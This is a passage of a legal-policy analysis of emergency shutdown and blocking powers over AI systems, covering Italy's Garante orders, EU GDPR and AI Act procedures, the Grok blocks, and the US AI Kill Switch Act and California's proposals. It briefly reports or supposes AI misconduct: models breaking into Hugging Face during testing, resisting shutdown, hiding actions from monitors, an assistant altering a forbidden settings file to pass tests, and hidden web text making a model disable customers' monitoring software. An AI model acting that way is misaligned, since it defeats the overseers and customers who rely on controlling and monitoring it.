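Whether a company sues depends on more than money. Companies are more likely to sue when they think the evidence is weak, so we can't infer from the government's losses in court what share of all its orders are unjustified. Fear of the agency can also deter a company that can afford to sue. Anthropic sued the Pentagon within days of the March designation, after the relationship had already broken down, but it never sued Commerce over the June order.

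## Italy's blocks on chatbots and the European Union's urgent procedures

Xiaomi and Anthropic had to sue before anyone outside the government reviewed the orders against them. In the European Union, regulators from other countries can also review an urgent order, sometimes without a lawsuit.

Italy has issued the best-known European orders against AI systems. Its data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against three popular chatbots since 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot can't serve people in Italy without handling their data, so such a ban in effect shuts it down there.

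### One signature

Replika is an app that creates a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner. After journalists reported on tests of Replika, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered the app's American developer, Luka, to stop using the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) lists the grounds. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and it did not block users who said they were children. App-store reviewers complained of sexually inappropriate replies. Luka's privacy policy left out basic information that the GDPR requires.

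The order covered adults as well as children, partly because Luka did not check users' ages. The Fable 5 shutdown affected Americans for a similar reason.

Stanzione signed the order alone. The Garante's internal rules let the president act for its four-member board when a case is too urgent to wait for a meeting. Like FISA's emergency finding, this condition concerns only time. The board must then ratify the order at its next available meeting, within 30 days. If the board doesn't ratify it in time, the order loses its effect from the day the president adopted it. Because the president sits on the board, ratification is a review by colleagues rather than an independent one.

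On March 30, 2023, Stanzione used the same procedure against OpenAI, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach. He objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Il Foglio (2023) called the decision the first of its kind.

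In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, Carlo Blengino complained that the order gave no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. The dates support his complaint, since the whole board held a video call with OpenAI's managers on April 5 and ratified the order on April 8. If the board's four members could join a call with a foreign company within six days of the order, they could probably have met before the block began.

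On April 11 the board agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met seven conditions by April 30. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists them. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data, let people object to that use, and correct or delete false information about them. It also had to ask users in Italy their age. Two further conditions, a plan for stronger age checks and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on April 28 (Fortune, 2023), after 29 days. OpenAI had added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training and an age check for new Italian users, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023).

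Luka waited much longer. It asked the Garante to lift the Replika order on March 31 and again on April 26, and had a hearing on May 31. On June 22, 140 days after the order, the board agreed to suspend it conditionally. The order was still in force then, so the board must have ratified it in time. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes what Luka changed. New users had to give a birth date showing they were at least 18, and anyone who failed had to wait 24 hours before trying another date. If users later mentioned being a child, the app prompted them for their birth date again. Luka also promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. In a letter of July 14, 2023, it said the required features were in place but described the Italian reopening as still to come.

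The 30-day limit therefore protected neither company for long. The board has no deadline for answering a request to lift an order it has ratified. OpenAI got its conditions in 12 days, perhaps because its problems were easier to fix or because far more Italians had noticed that ChatGPT was unavailable.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision it announced in May 2025, and opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025). Luka challenged the fine in court.

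### The fine against OpenAI

The Garante's case against OpenAI continued after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It objected to the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and the lack of a legal basis for training. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it and had not run the information campaign that the authority had required in 2023.

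By then, OpenAI had a recognized base in Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it is based, which leads cross-border cases. A company without an EU base can face every national authority separately. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings on January 26, 2024, and the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's subsidiary on February 15. The Garante sent the Irish authority the part of the case about continuing violations but kept the part about violations it considered finished.

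On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the trial court in Rome, annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case in February 2024, because it had not yet made a final decision. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. By its own terms, the opinion "mainly" concerned continuing violations, and she took that word to mean it could also cover finished ones. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

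In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment by legal scholars, questions whether the Irish authority can, because OpenAI had no Irish base when the conduct took place. If the critics are right, nobody can punish violations dating from ChatGPT's launch, and another developer could end the cases against it by opening an office in the EU at the right moment. An appeal was still possible when Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported the ruling.

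The court never reviewed the urgent order in this case, because OpenAI challenged the fine and the campaign. The block had ended almost three years before the judgment. Even temporary relief from the block would probably have come too late. On February 12, 2025, the judge scheduled a hearing on suspending the fine, and she ruled 37 days later, on March 21. The block on ChatGPT had lasted only 29 days. She also required OpenAI to provide a guarantee for the full €15 million.

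### DeepSeek and a "definitive" emergency measure

In January 2025 a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek gained millions of users within days. The Garante sent questions to DeepSeek's two operating companies on January 28. They replied the next day that they did not operate in Italy, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people who had already registered could still use the website from Italy.

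On January 30 all four board members approved a ban on using Italian users' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives several grounds: the companies had not answered the main questions, had published their privacy policy only in English, stored data in China, and had no representative in the EU.

This procedure was better than the one in 2023, because DeepSeek could respond before the decision and the full board made it. But the board called the ban "definitive" and set no end date, while saying that its investigation was still under way. In its haste, it also dated DeepSeek's privacy policy to December 5, 2025, ten months after the order itself.

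The Garante's July 2026 summary of its work, *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, mentions the DeepSeek order but no decision to lift it. The order had limited reach from the start because DeepSeek had already published model weights, which anyone in Italy could run without sending data to China.

The Garante has also used urgent bans against systems other than chatbots, according to the same summary. It ordered Amazon's Italian logistics company to stop using data about the health, union activity and private lives of more than 1,800 warehouse workers. The data was sensitive, but the company kept it for up to ten years after a worker left, which suggests a long-standing violation more than a sudden danger. Article 58 doesn't limit bans to emergencies, so the Garante didn't have to prove there was one.

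### Three months under Article 66

Article 66 of the GDPR sets firmer limits on urgent measures when a company's lead authority is in another EU country. In exceptional circumstances, a national authority can bypass the lead authority if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The measure applies only in that national authority's own country and lasts at most three months. The national authority must promptly send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission.

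If the authority thinks a lasting measure is urgently needed, it can ask the board for an urgent opinion or a binding decision. The board has two weeks to adopt one by a simple majority. Without further action, the national measure expires.

None of the three chatbot orders was subject to Article 66's time limit, because the Garante considered that none of the companies had an EU base at the time. Luka claimed to have one in the Netherlands but never named the Dutch company or provided documents. The limit would have ended the Replika order in early May 2023, seven weeks before the Garante suspended it. A developer with an EU base, such as an office in Dublin, is therefore better protected against a long block in Italy than one without.

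The board decides for itself whether to extend a national authority's temporary ban across Europe, as two cases show. In May 2021 Hamburg's authority barred Facebook for three months from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, and asked the board to make the ban permanent across Europe. The board refused in July because it did not find that the conditions for urgent final measures were met, but it told the Irish authority to investigate. In July 2023 Norway's authority banned Meta for three months from using personal data for targeted advertising without consent. In October a majority of the regulators on the board voted to tell the Irish authority to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area, which covers 30 countries, including Norway.

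### The AI Act's procedure for risky systems

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, borrows its urgent procedure from product safety law. The authorities that apply it are national market surveillance authorities, which also check products such as toys and machinery. Articles 79 and 81 set out these steps:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
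2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company fails to act, the authority takes provisional measures in its own country, such as a ban on supplying the system. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and includes the company's arguments.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright, such as AI that manipulates people into seriously harming themselves.
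5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must take appropriate restrictive measures too.
6. If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the company. It must decide within six months of the original notice, or within 60 days for a banned practice. The country must withdraw a measure that the Commission finds unjustified.

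Suppose Spain bans a program that ranks job applicants and notifies the other member states on March 1, 2028. They have until June 1 to object. If Denmark objects in May, the Commission has until September 1 to decide, and the program can stay off the Spanish market until then. The Act doesn't say what happens if the Commission misses its deadline, but the Spanish ban would presumably continue.

The company normally gets a hearing before any of these measures, with at least ten working days to prepare. The EU's general market surveillance regulation lets an authority skip this step in an urgent case. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure, but the regulation sets no fixed deadline for either.

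These rules make it harder to act on a weak case than Article 58 of the GDPR does. The authority must evaluate the system, find both a risk and a violation, and usually give the company a chance to fix the problem. A bad privacy policy would not be enough by itself. The weak point is the fifth step, where one country's provisional measure becomes a reason for restrictions across the EU if no one objects.

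Articles 79 and 81 began to apply on August 2, 2026. In May, the EU had agreed on changes to the Act that DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes as especially important for industrial AI and products already covered by other laws. The changes postpone the rules for most high-risk systems, including programs that rank job applicants, until December 2027. For now, national authorities therefore have fewer violations to act on, mainly banned practices and failures to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

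### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

General-purpose models such as Fable 5, which can do many kinds of work, fall under a separate part of the Act. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a model's developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. A developer that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

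Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Oddly, under the article, a request to withdraw the model only has to meet the general requirement that any request be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect stronger evidence for withdrawing a model than for reducing a risk, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The EU left that condition to judges, although Congress wrote a similar one into the food recall law.

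The developer has the same right to a hearing as a company facing a national measure, so in an urgent case the Commission can act first and review its own decision afterwards. Article 93 sets no expiry date and no period for other regulators to object, although a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model beforehand.

The Commission's powers under Article 93 also began to apply on August 2, 2026, so there is hardly any practice to judge them by. They may matter more for chatbots than the national procedure does. Where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the chatbot built on it, the Act gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot. In its November 2025 proposal for the 2026 changes, the Commission sought to make the AI Office solely responsible for most such systems. A single regulator can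 act faster than 27, but regulators in other countries would then have no national measure to check.

### Going to court in Europe

A company can challenge a national order in that country's courts, as OpenAI did in Rome. If the case depends on the meaning of EU law, the judge can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which usually takes more than a year to answer. A company challenging a Commission decision sues in the EU's General Court instead, and normally has two months to file.

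Filing a case doesn't suspend the Commission's decision. The company has to ask for interim relief and show that its case is plausible, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. This resembles the *Winter* test for injunctions, with a somewhat lower bar for the merits. The president of the General Court can grant relief within days, even before hearing the other side. But EU judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, so relief is hard to get for a large developer with other products.

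In September 2023 the General Court's president temporarily released Amazon from a duty to publish information about the advertisements on its site. The Court of Justice's vice-president reversed that decision in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in the law's aims. A developer asking to put a model back into service would likewise have to show that the harm to it outweighed the public interest in safety.

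### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10, relying on a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online platforms to keep out prohibited content. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it the next day, citing the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998, which forbids obscene material online. The regulator had sent notices to xAI and the social network X on January 3 and 8, and found the companies' reliance on users' complaints inadequate.

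Malaysia lifted its 12-day block on January 23, after X added safeguards. Indonesia lifted its 22-day block on February 1, based on written commitments from X, and warned that it could block Grok again. Both governments had called their blocks temporary without setting an end date, and in each country the authority that imposed the block also decided when to lift it. The June order against Fable 5 ended in much the same way.

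The evidence against Grok was much easier to check because the images were circulating in public. Malaysia had also made a written request for a fix, so nobody had to argue later about whether it had asked. These cases suggest that a government can act quickly and still document its request.

The Garante handled the same kind of harm more selectively. It warned users of Grok, ChatGPT and similar tools that making fake images with them could be illegal, and called on providers to design safer services. It imposed a provisional ban on the company behind Clothoff, an app that makes people in photographs appear naked. That company is in the British Virgin Islands, while X has its European base in Ireland, so the one-stop shop may partly explain why the Garante treated them differently. The result was still proportionate, because blocking Clothoff deprives the public of little, whereas blocking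 a general chatbot also stops people from using it for harmless work.

### When regulators check each other

Review by other regulators has advantages over a hurried hearing before a judge. Regulators employ engineers and have seen similar products, so they need less time to understand the evidence, and they can rerun a test on the same system. They also share responsibility for public safety but usually had no part in the original decision, so they can more easily say that a colleague in another country has overreacted.

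The Italian cases also show the value of comparing regulators' responses. After the ChatGPT block, the European authorities' joint board set up a task force to exchange information, and the other authorities did not impose similar blocks. Several of them later transferred their own OpenAI cases to Ireland, while the Garante kept part of its case. Judge Colla cited those transfers in support of her ruling. The disagreement among expert regulators gave her useful evidence even though nobody had formally reviewed the Garante's decision.

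But regulators also have reasons not to object. Checking another country's evidence takes staff away from their own cases, and each regulator can assume that another has done it. An objection may also annoy an authority whose support they will need next year. Staying silent carries very little risk, whereas a regulator that objects could be blamed if the system later hurts someone. If three months pass without an objection, regulators in the other 26 countries may have found the evidence convincing, or they may not have read it.

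The AI Act treats both kinds of silence as agreement, whereas an FDA food detention ends if the agency doesn't rule on an appeal in time. The EU already has a better model in Article 66 of the GDPR, which requires regulators to vote before a national measure can last longer than three months. The Hamburg and Norwegian cases suggest that regulators who must vote distinguish between requests.

The AI Act could use a similar rule without making all 27 countries study every case. Two authorities, chosen by lot from those with suitable technical staff, could have 30 days to examine the evidence, hear the company and publish a short opinion. If both supported the measure, it would continue and could spread to other countries. If either disagreed, the Commission would have to decide. If neither answered, the measure would apply only in the country that imposed it and expire after three months. The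 company could still go to court, where the judge would have an independent technical opinion.

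## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposed shutdown order

The Garante used a privacy law to block chatbots, and Commerce used an export law to stop Fable 5. Two American proposals from 2026, a bill in Congress and a set of recommendations for California's legislature, would create shutdown powers written for AI models. Neither had become law by early December.

### The breach behind the bill

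On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act.

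The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to this breach and to the Fable 5 dispute, where Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill might not have applied to either. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and the breach began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The government could reply that the test ended once the models reached another company's servers. The bill also requires an incident that has already occurred outside testing, but the government's public complaint about Fable 5 was about a jailbreak that researchers had found.

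The dates may explain the poor fit. The text Lieu posted is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach gave the sponsors a good moment to introduce the bill, but they had probably settled its main terms by then.

### Who the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the new power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks.

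The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A large software firm could therefore qualify by selling a product built on another developer's model. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use is exempt.

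The revenue test could exempt new models. Fable 5, for example, launched in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, a developer's newest model would be exempt for the rest of its launch year, when people know least about it. A court might avoid this by treating a whole family of models, such as Claude, as one system.

The Secretary could also fix the problem by rule. The bill tells the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses and the risks to national security. Annual updates make sense because computing costs change quickly. But a future Secretary could cut the revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 million without a vote in Congress. This rulemaking power does not extend to the definition of a covered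 incident, so the Secretary could bring more companies under the law but could not change which incidents trigger it.

### Building the switch

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary must issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a system from producing replies, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Most developers of hosted models can already do these things. The requirement matters more for a system that runs inside other companies' products, where its developer may not know everything that depends on it.

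The Secretary must also consider requiring milder controls for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the system, disabling one capability, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

These duties concern what the company must be able to do. Section (c) of the bill sets separate conditions for emergency orders. A company might have to build a control for use at the first sign of danger, but under that section the Secretary could not order the company to use it until an incident had occurred.

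### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary can issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determining that one of these has happened outside testing:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
2. conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
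3. concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill requires that an incident has already happened, which excludes some of the strongest cases for acting early. Suppose the FBI learns on Monday that a group plans to use a hosted model to attack a city's water supply on Friday. The Secretary could warn the developer but could not issue an order under this bill unless an earlier incident qualified. The phenformin suspension, by contrast, was based on a forecast of deaths in the months ahead.

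Three of the four categories require no minimum harm. Suppose a customer tells an AI programming assistant not to change a settings file, and the assistant changes it anyway to make a program pass its tests. The customer notices and restores the file within a minute. Read literally, the bill could treat this as a loss of control, since its examples include a system that alters "operational rules" without permission. Thousands of businesses use AI agents, so the Secretary could probably find a similar incident at every large developer.

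It makes sense to have no harm threshold for some of these incidents. A system that hides its actions from its monitoring software may do serious damage later, and officials should not have to wait for ten deaths. But the same finding permits every measure in the bill, from suspending one account to a complete shutdown.

The main limit is that the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A shutdown over one settings file would very likely fail this test. But the test doesn't mention the harm the order itself would do, which Califano's criteria for phenformin did cover. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this duty for orders.

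The first category also does not specify who must interfere with the shutdown instruction, so an employee who sabotaged the switch could trigger an order as easily as a model that resisted the instruction. The government might even argue that a company's refusal to shut down counts as interference.

### After the order arrives

The company must preserve the model weights and the system's telemetry, the technical records of how it has been running. This protects both the company and the public, because a reviewer can later test the same model and check what it did. The company must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. Notifying users would make it very difficult to keep an order secret, whereas the June letter was public mainly because Anthropic chose to announce it.

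The Secretary must then use an audit or inspection to check that the company complied. The bill requires no similar check on whether the danger was real. It does require a report to Congress describing the incident, the finding that led to the order, the measures ordered and the company's name. But it sets no deadline for the report and does not require officials to publish it. It also exempts from public-records laws the nonpublic information that a company submits, so outsiders might never see the technical evidence.

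The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary, again acting through the CISA director, has five days to decide. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the petition fails, whereas a food detention ends when the FDA misses its deadline on an appeal. Treating silence as a refusal tells the company when it can stop waiting, but it also lets officials reject the petition without explaining why the company's evidence is wrong.

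The company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the original order, and the bill doesn't require it to ask the Secretary for reconsideration first. Skipping that step might be wise, because the D.C. Circuit normally won't hear a company's challenge while its request for reconsideration is pending at the agency. A company that asks for reconsideration could therefore wait up to five days for the same officials to review their order before the court will hear its case.

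Court review under the bill would still be better than the review available to Anthropic in June. The bill lacks the export law's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges could probably set aside an order that ignored important evidence. But they would normally work from the government's own record, without hearing witnesses. The bill also gives only the company the right to petition, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another basis for its suit.

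The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and an order would remain in force until the Secretary lifted it or a court suspended or overturned it. The government would never need a judge's approval, whereas an emergency FISA wiretap ends after seven days unless a judge approves it. A company that won its challenge would receive no compensation under the bill for lost revenue.

### Twenty million dollars a day

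A company that violates the emergency provisions faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The maximum for other violations is $2 million. The Secretary can impose either penalty only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and must consider factors such as good faith. A company has 30 days to correct a trivial violation or a technical defect before it counts.

A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.37 million a day on average. The maximum penalty of $20 million is about 15 times that. If the company would owe the full penalty only if a court upheld the order, keeping the system running would make financial sense only if the chance of losing were below about 7 percent ($1.37 million divided by $20 million). Even that figure overstates the case for disobeying, because revenue isn't profit and the bill doesn't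 say that winning in court would cancel the penalty.

The same penalty is much less of a threat to a larger developer. A company earning $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in $20 million a day, and one earning $20 billion takes in about $55 million. The second company could pay the maximum and keep almost $35 million of each day's revenue. It would still have other reasons to obey, because the Attorney General could seek a federal court injunction, and defying one is contempt of court. But a penalty based on a percentage of revenue, like the fines in the EU's AI Act, would affect companies of different sizes more evenly.

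Heavy penalties can raise a constitutional problem. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), a case about railroad rates in Minnesota, the Supreme Court objected to penalties so severe that companies would be afraid to test a law in court. The AI Kill Switch Act probably avoids this problem, because a company can obey an order and challenge it at the same time.

Obeying while suing is expensive too. In Anthropic's case over its Pentagon designation, the D.C. Circuit took 30 days from filing to refuse a stay and 200 days to rule. Those waits would cost a company at the revenue threshold about $41 million and $274 million. Even a company that expects to win might settle if officials offer to lift the order immediately in return for a new safeguard, since almost any concession worth less than $41 million is cheaper than waiting a month for a stay. The case would then end without a ruling, much as the June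 dispute did.

### California's conditions

California already requires developers to report serious incidents. Under Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, they normally have 15 days, according to a legislative analysis from the California State Assembly. If an incident presents an imminent threat, they must inform law enforcement within 24 hours. The federal bill allows 15 days in every case.

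Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of September 18, 2026, gave California's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend stronger measures. Newsom asked whether the state should require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an independent organization regularly verify that it works. He also asked about placing independent reviewers inside developers' offices, having them verify safety documents, and adding loss-of-control incidents to the list that companies must report. He didn't specifically ask whether officials should be able to use the switch themselves.

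The agency's report, published on November 18, recommended that the state be able to order a shutdown if it had "credible reason" to see an imminent threat and the company could not or would not act. The order would take effect immediately, pending judicial review. A company could contest lesser corrective orders before they became binding. The report's advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies legal systems for AI, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

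Unlike the federal bill, this proposal would let officials act before anyone is harmed. "Credible reason" is a fairly low standard of evidence that one plausible warning might meet. The second condition partly offsets this. To show that a company will not act, officials would normally have to warn it of the danger and let it respond, as the FDA does before ordering a food recall.

The phrase "will not act" needs a definition, though. A company might refuse to withdraw a model because it thinks the danger is minor, or it might offer a smaller fix than the one officials want. If any disagreement counts as a refusal, the condition won't stop many orders. An independent finding that the company's fix is inadequate would be a stronger basis for an order.

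California may eventually have organizations that can make such a finding. In September, Newsom signed two bills to certify independent reviewers of AI systems and to regulate AI auditors. But the executive order gives the state until May 1, 2027, just to post the requirements for reviewers applying for certification. Any shutdown law that takes effect sooner would have to rely on someone else to make the finding.

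Giving companies time to contest lesser orders is fair, but it could encourage officials to choose a shutdown because it is faster. Suppose an official wants to disable a model's web browsing tonight. A corrective order might take a week if the company objects, while a shutdown order would take effect immediately. The legislature could avoid creating this incentive by letting a narrow restriction take effect at once in any case that would justify a shutdown.

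A state shutdown would also affect users outside California. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, and a hosted model normally uses the same weights for customers everywhere. A developer would probably argue that California was interfering with commerce in other states. Limiting the order to users in California would weaken that argument, but it would leave the danger in place elsewhere.

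### One incident, two outcomes

Suppose both proposals are law by the spring of 2028. A San Francisco developer earns $500 million a year from a hosted model, and two electricity companies use the model to plan repairs. On Friday, April 28, a researcher tells the developer and both governments about a flaw. In tests, text hidden on a web page made the model switch off the software that its customers use to monitor it. The developer promises a fix by Tuesday.

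Homeland Security can't issue an order yet, because nothing has happened outside a test. California can't order a shutdown either, as long as the developer is acting. At 10 am on Monday, May 1, hidden text makes the model switch off a freight company's monitoring software for 40 minutes. Nobody is hurt, and the company loses no money.

The federal bill now permits an order because it lists subverting a monitoring mechanism as an example of a loss of control. The table assumes that the Secretary orders a full shutdown that evening and that the D.C. Circuit moves as fast as it did in Anthropic's case.

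| Date in 2028 | What happens | Revenue lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 6 pm | The Secretary orders a shutdown | None |
| May 3 | The developer petitions the Secretary; the model stays offline | $2.7 million |
| May 8 | The Secretary has not answered, so the petition fails | $9.6 million |
| May 9 | The developer petitions the D.C. Circuit and asks for a stay | $11 million |
| May 16 | The developer's own report on the incident is due | $21 million |
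| June 8 | The court rules on the stay | $52 million |
| November 25 | The court rules on the order | $285 million |

The developer has a strong argument that the shutdown was disproportionate. Officials could have ordered it to turn off web browsing, which would have blocked the hidden text. But even if the court agrees and grants a stay on June 8, the developer will already have lost more than a tenth of its annual revenue.

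In California, the attack on the freight company gives officials credible reason to fear one on the electricity companies. On Monday morning they ask the developer to turn off browsing until the fix is ready. The developer agrees by noon, so the state has no power to order a shutdown. The fix arrives on Tuesday, May 2. Officials can still propose a corrective order requiring an independent test of the fix, and the developer can contest that order before it takes effect.

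If the developer refuses on Monday, California can shut the model down that evening, and it will stay offline while a judge reviews the order. The state could also have acted on Friday if it had credible reason to think an attack was imminent and the developer had refused to fix the flaw. The federal bill would still have required officials to wait for an attack.

### For and against

The strongest argument for both proposals is the June order's weak legal basis. Lieu says the government needs a "clear authority and process" for shutting down a model that has gone out of control. Even with its gaps, his bill would let a company petition a named court and would set a trigger for orders written specifically for AI. But Commerce could still send another "is informed" letter under the export law when no incident met the bill's trigger.

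The bill's supporters also argue that a reliable off switch would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, compares it to brakes, which let people drive fast, and expects customers to trust developers who can stop their systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to other servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the bill but wants further measures against the risk of human extinction.

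Many of these arguments support making companies build and maintain the switch more than they support the government's power to use it. The same is true of the AI Policy Institute polling cited by the sponsors, in which 86 percent of voters favored a guaranteed shutdown capability. People can want every powerful model to have an off switch and still disagree about who should control it.

Some supporters also describe a broader power than the federal bill grants. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill lets the government issue an order only after an incident, although the incident need not have been catastrophic. California's proposal comes closer to the power Carson describes.

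TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns about whether businesses that depend on these models could keep operating if the government shut one down. The option of moving customers to an earlier version would partly address this concern, provided the older version doesn't have the same flaw and the customers have tested their products with it.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes California's recommendations and a similar proposal in Congress for relying on judgments without measurable definitions. It also warns that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has rehearsed the procedure or worked out which other systems would fail. California's plan for continuing independent checks of the switch would help with this lack of preparation. Defining the triggers is harder, because a measurable list could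 miss a new kind of danger. The federal bill's figures of ten deaths and $100 million are measurable, but officials can usually avoid them by relying on one of the other three categories.

Newsom mainly argues that the federal government has left AI companies to police themselves, and he wants Congress to adopt California's standards or treat them as a minimum. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

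### Other bills in Congress

At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber, elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18.

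By then the bill will be competing with the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". This wording would let officials act before an incident, but it seems to require a more severe danger than some of the categories in Lieu's bill do.

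A discussion draft followed within two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act led by Representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If a model never gets approval, no customers lose access to it, but the developer may have no revenue to pay for a long challenge.

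Senators from both parties discussed a similar power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a bill that would let the government block a model's release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

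The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, and the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding certain duties for developers. Hashim and colleagues note that the three newer proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Lieu also wants any federal standard to be a minimum. If Congress creates a shutdown power on those terms and California creates its own, a developer could receive two orders over the same incident. It would then have to win in both federal and state proceedings before putting the model back online.

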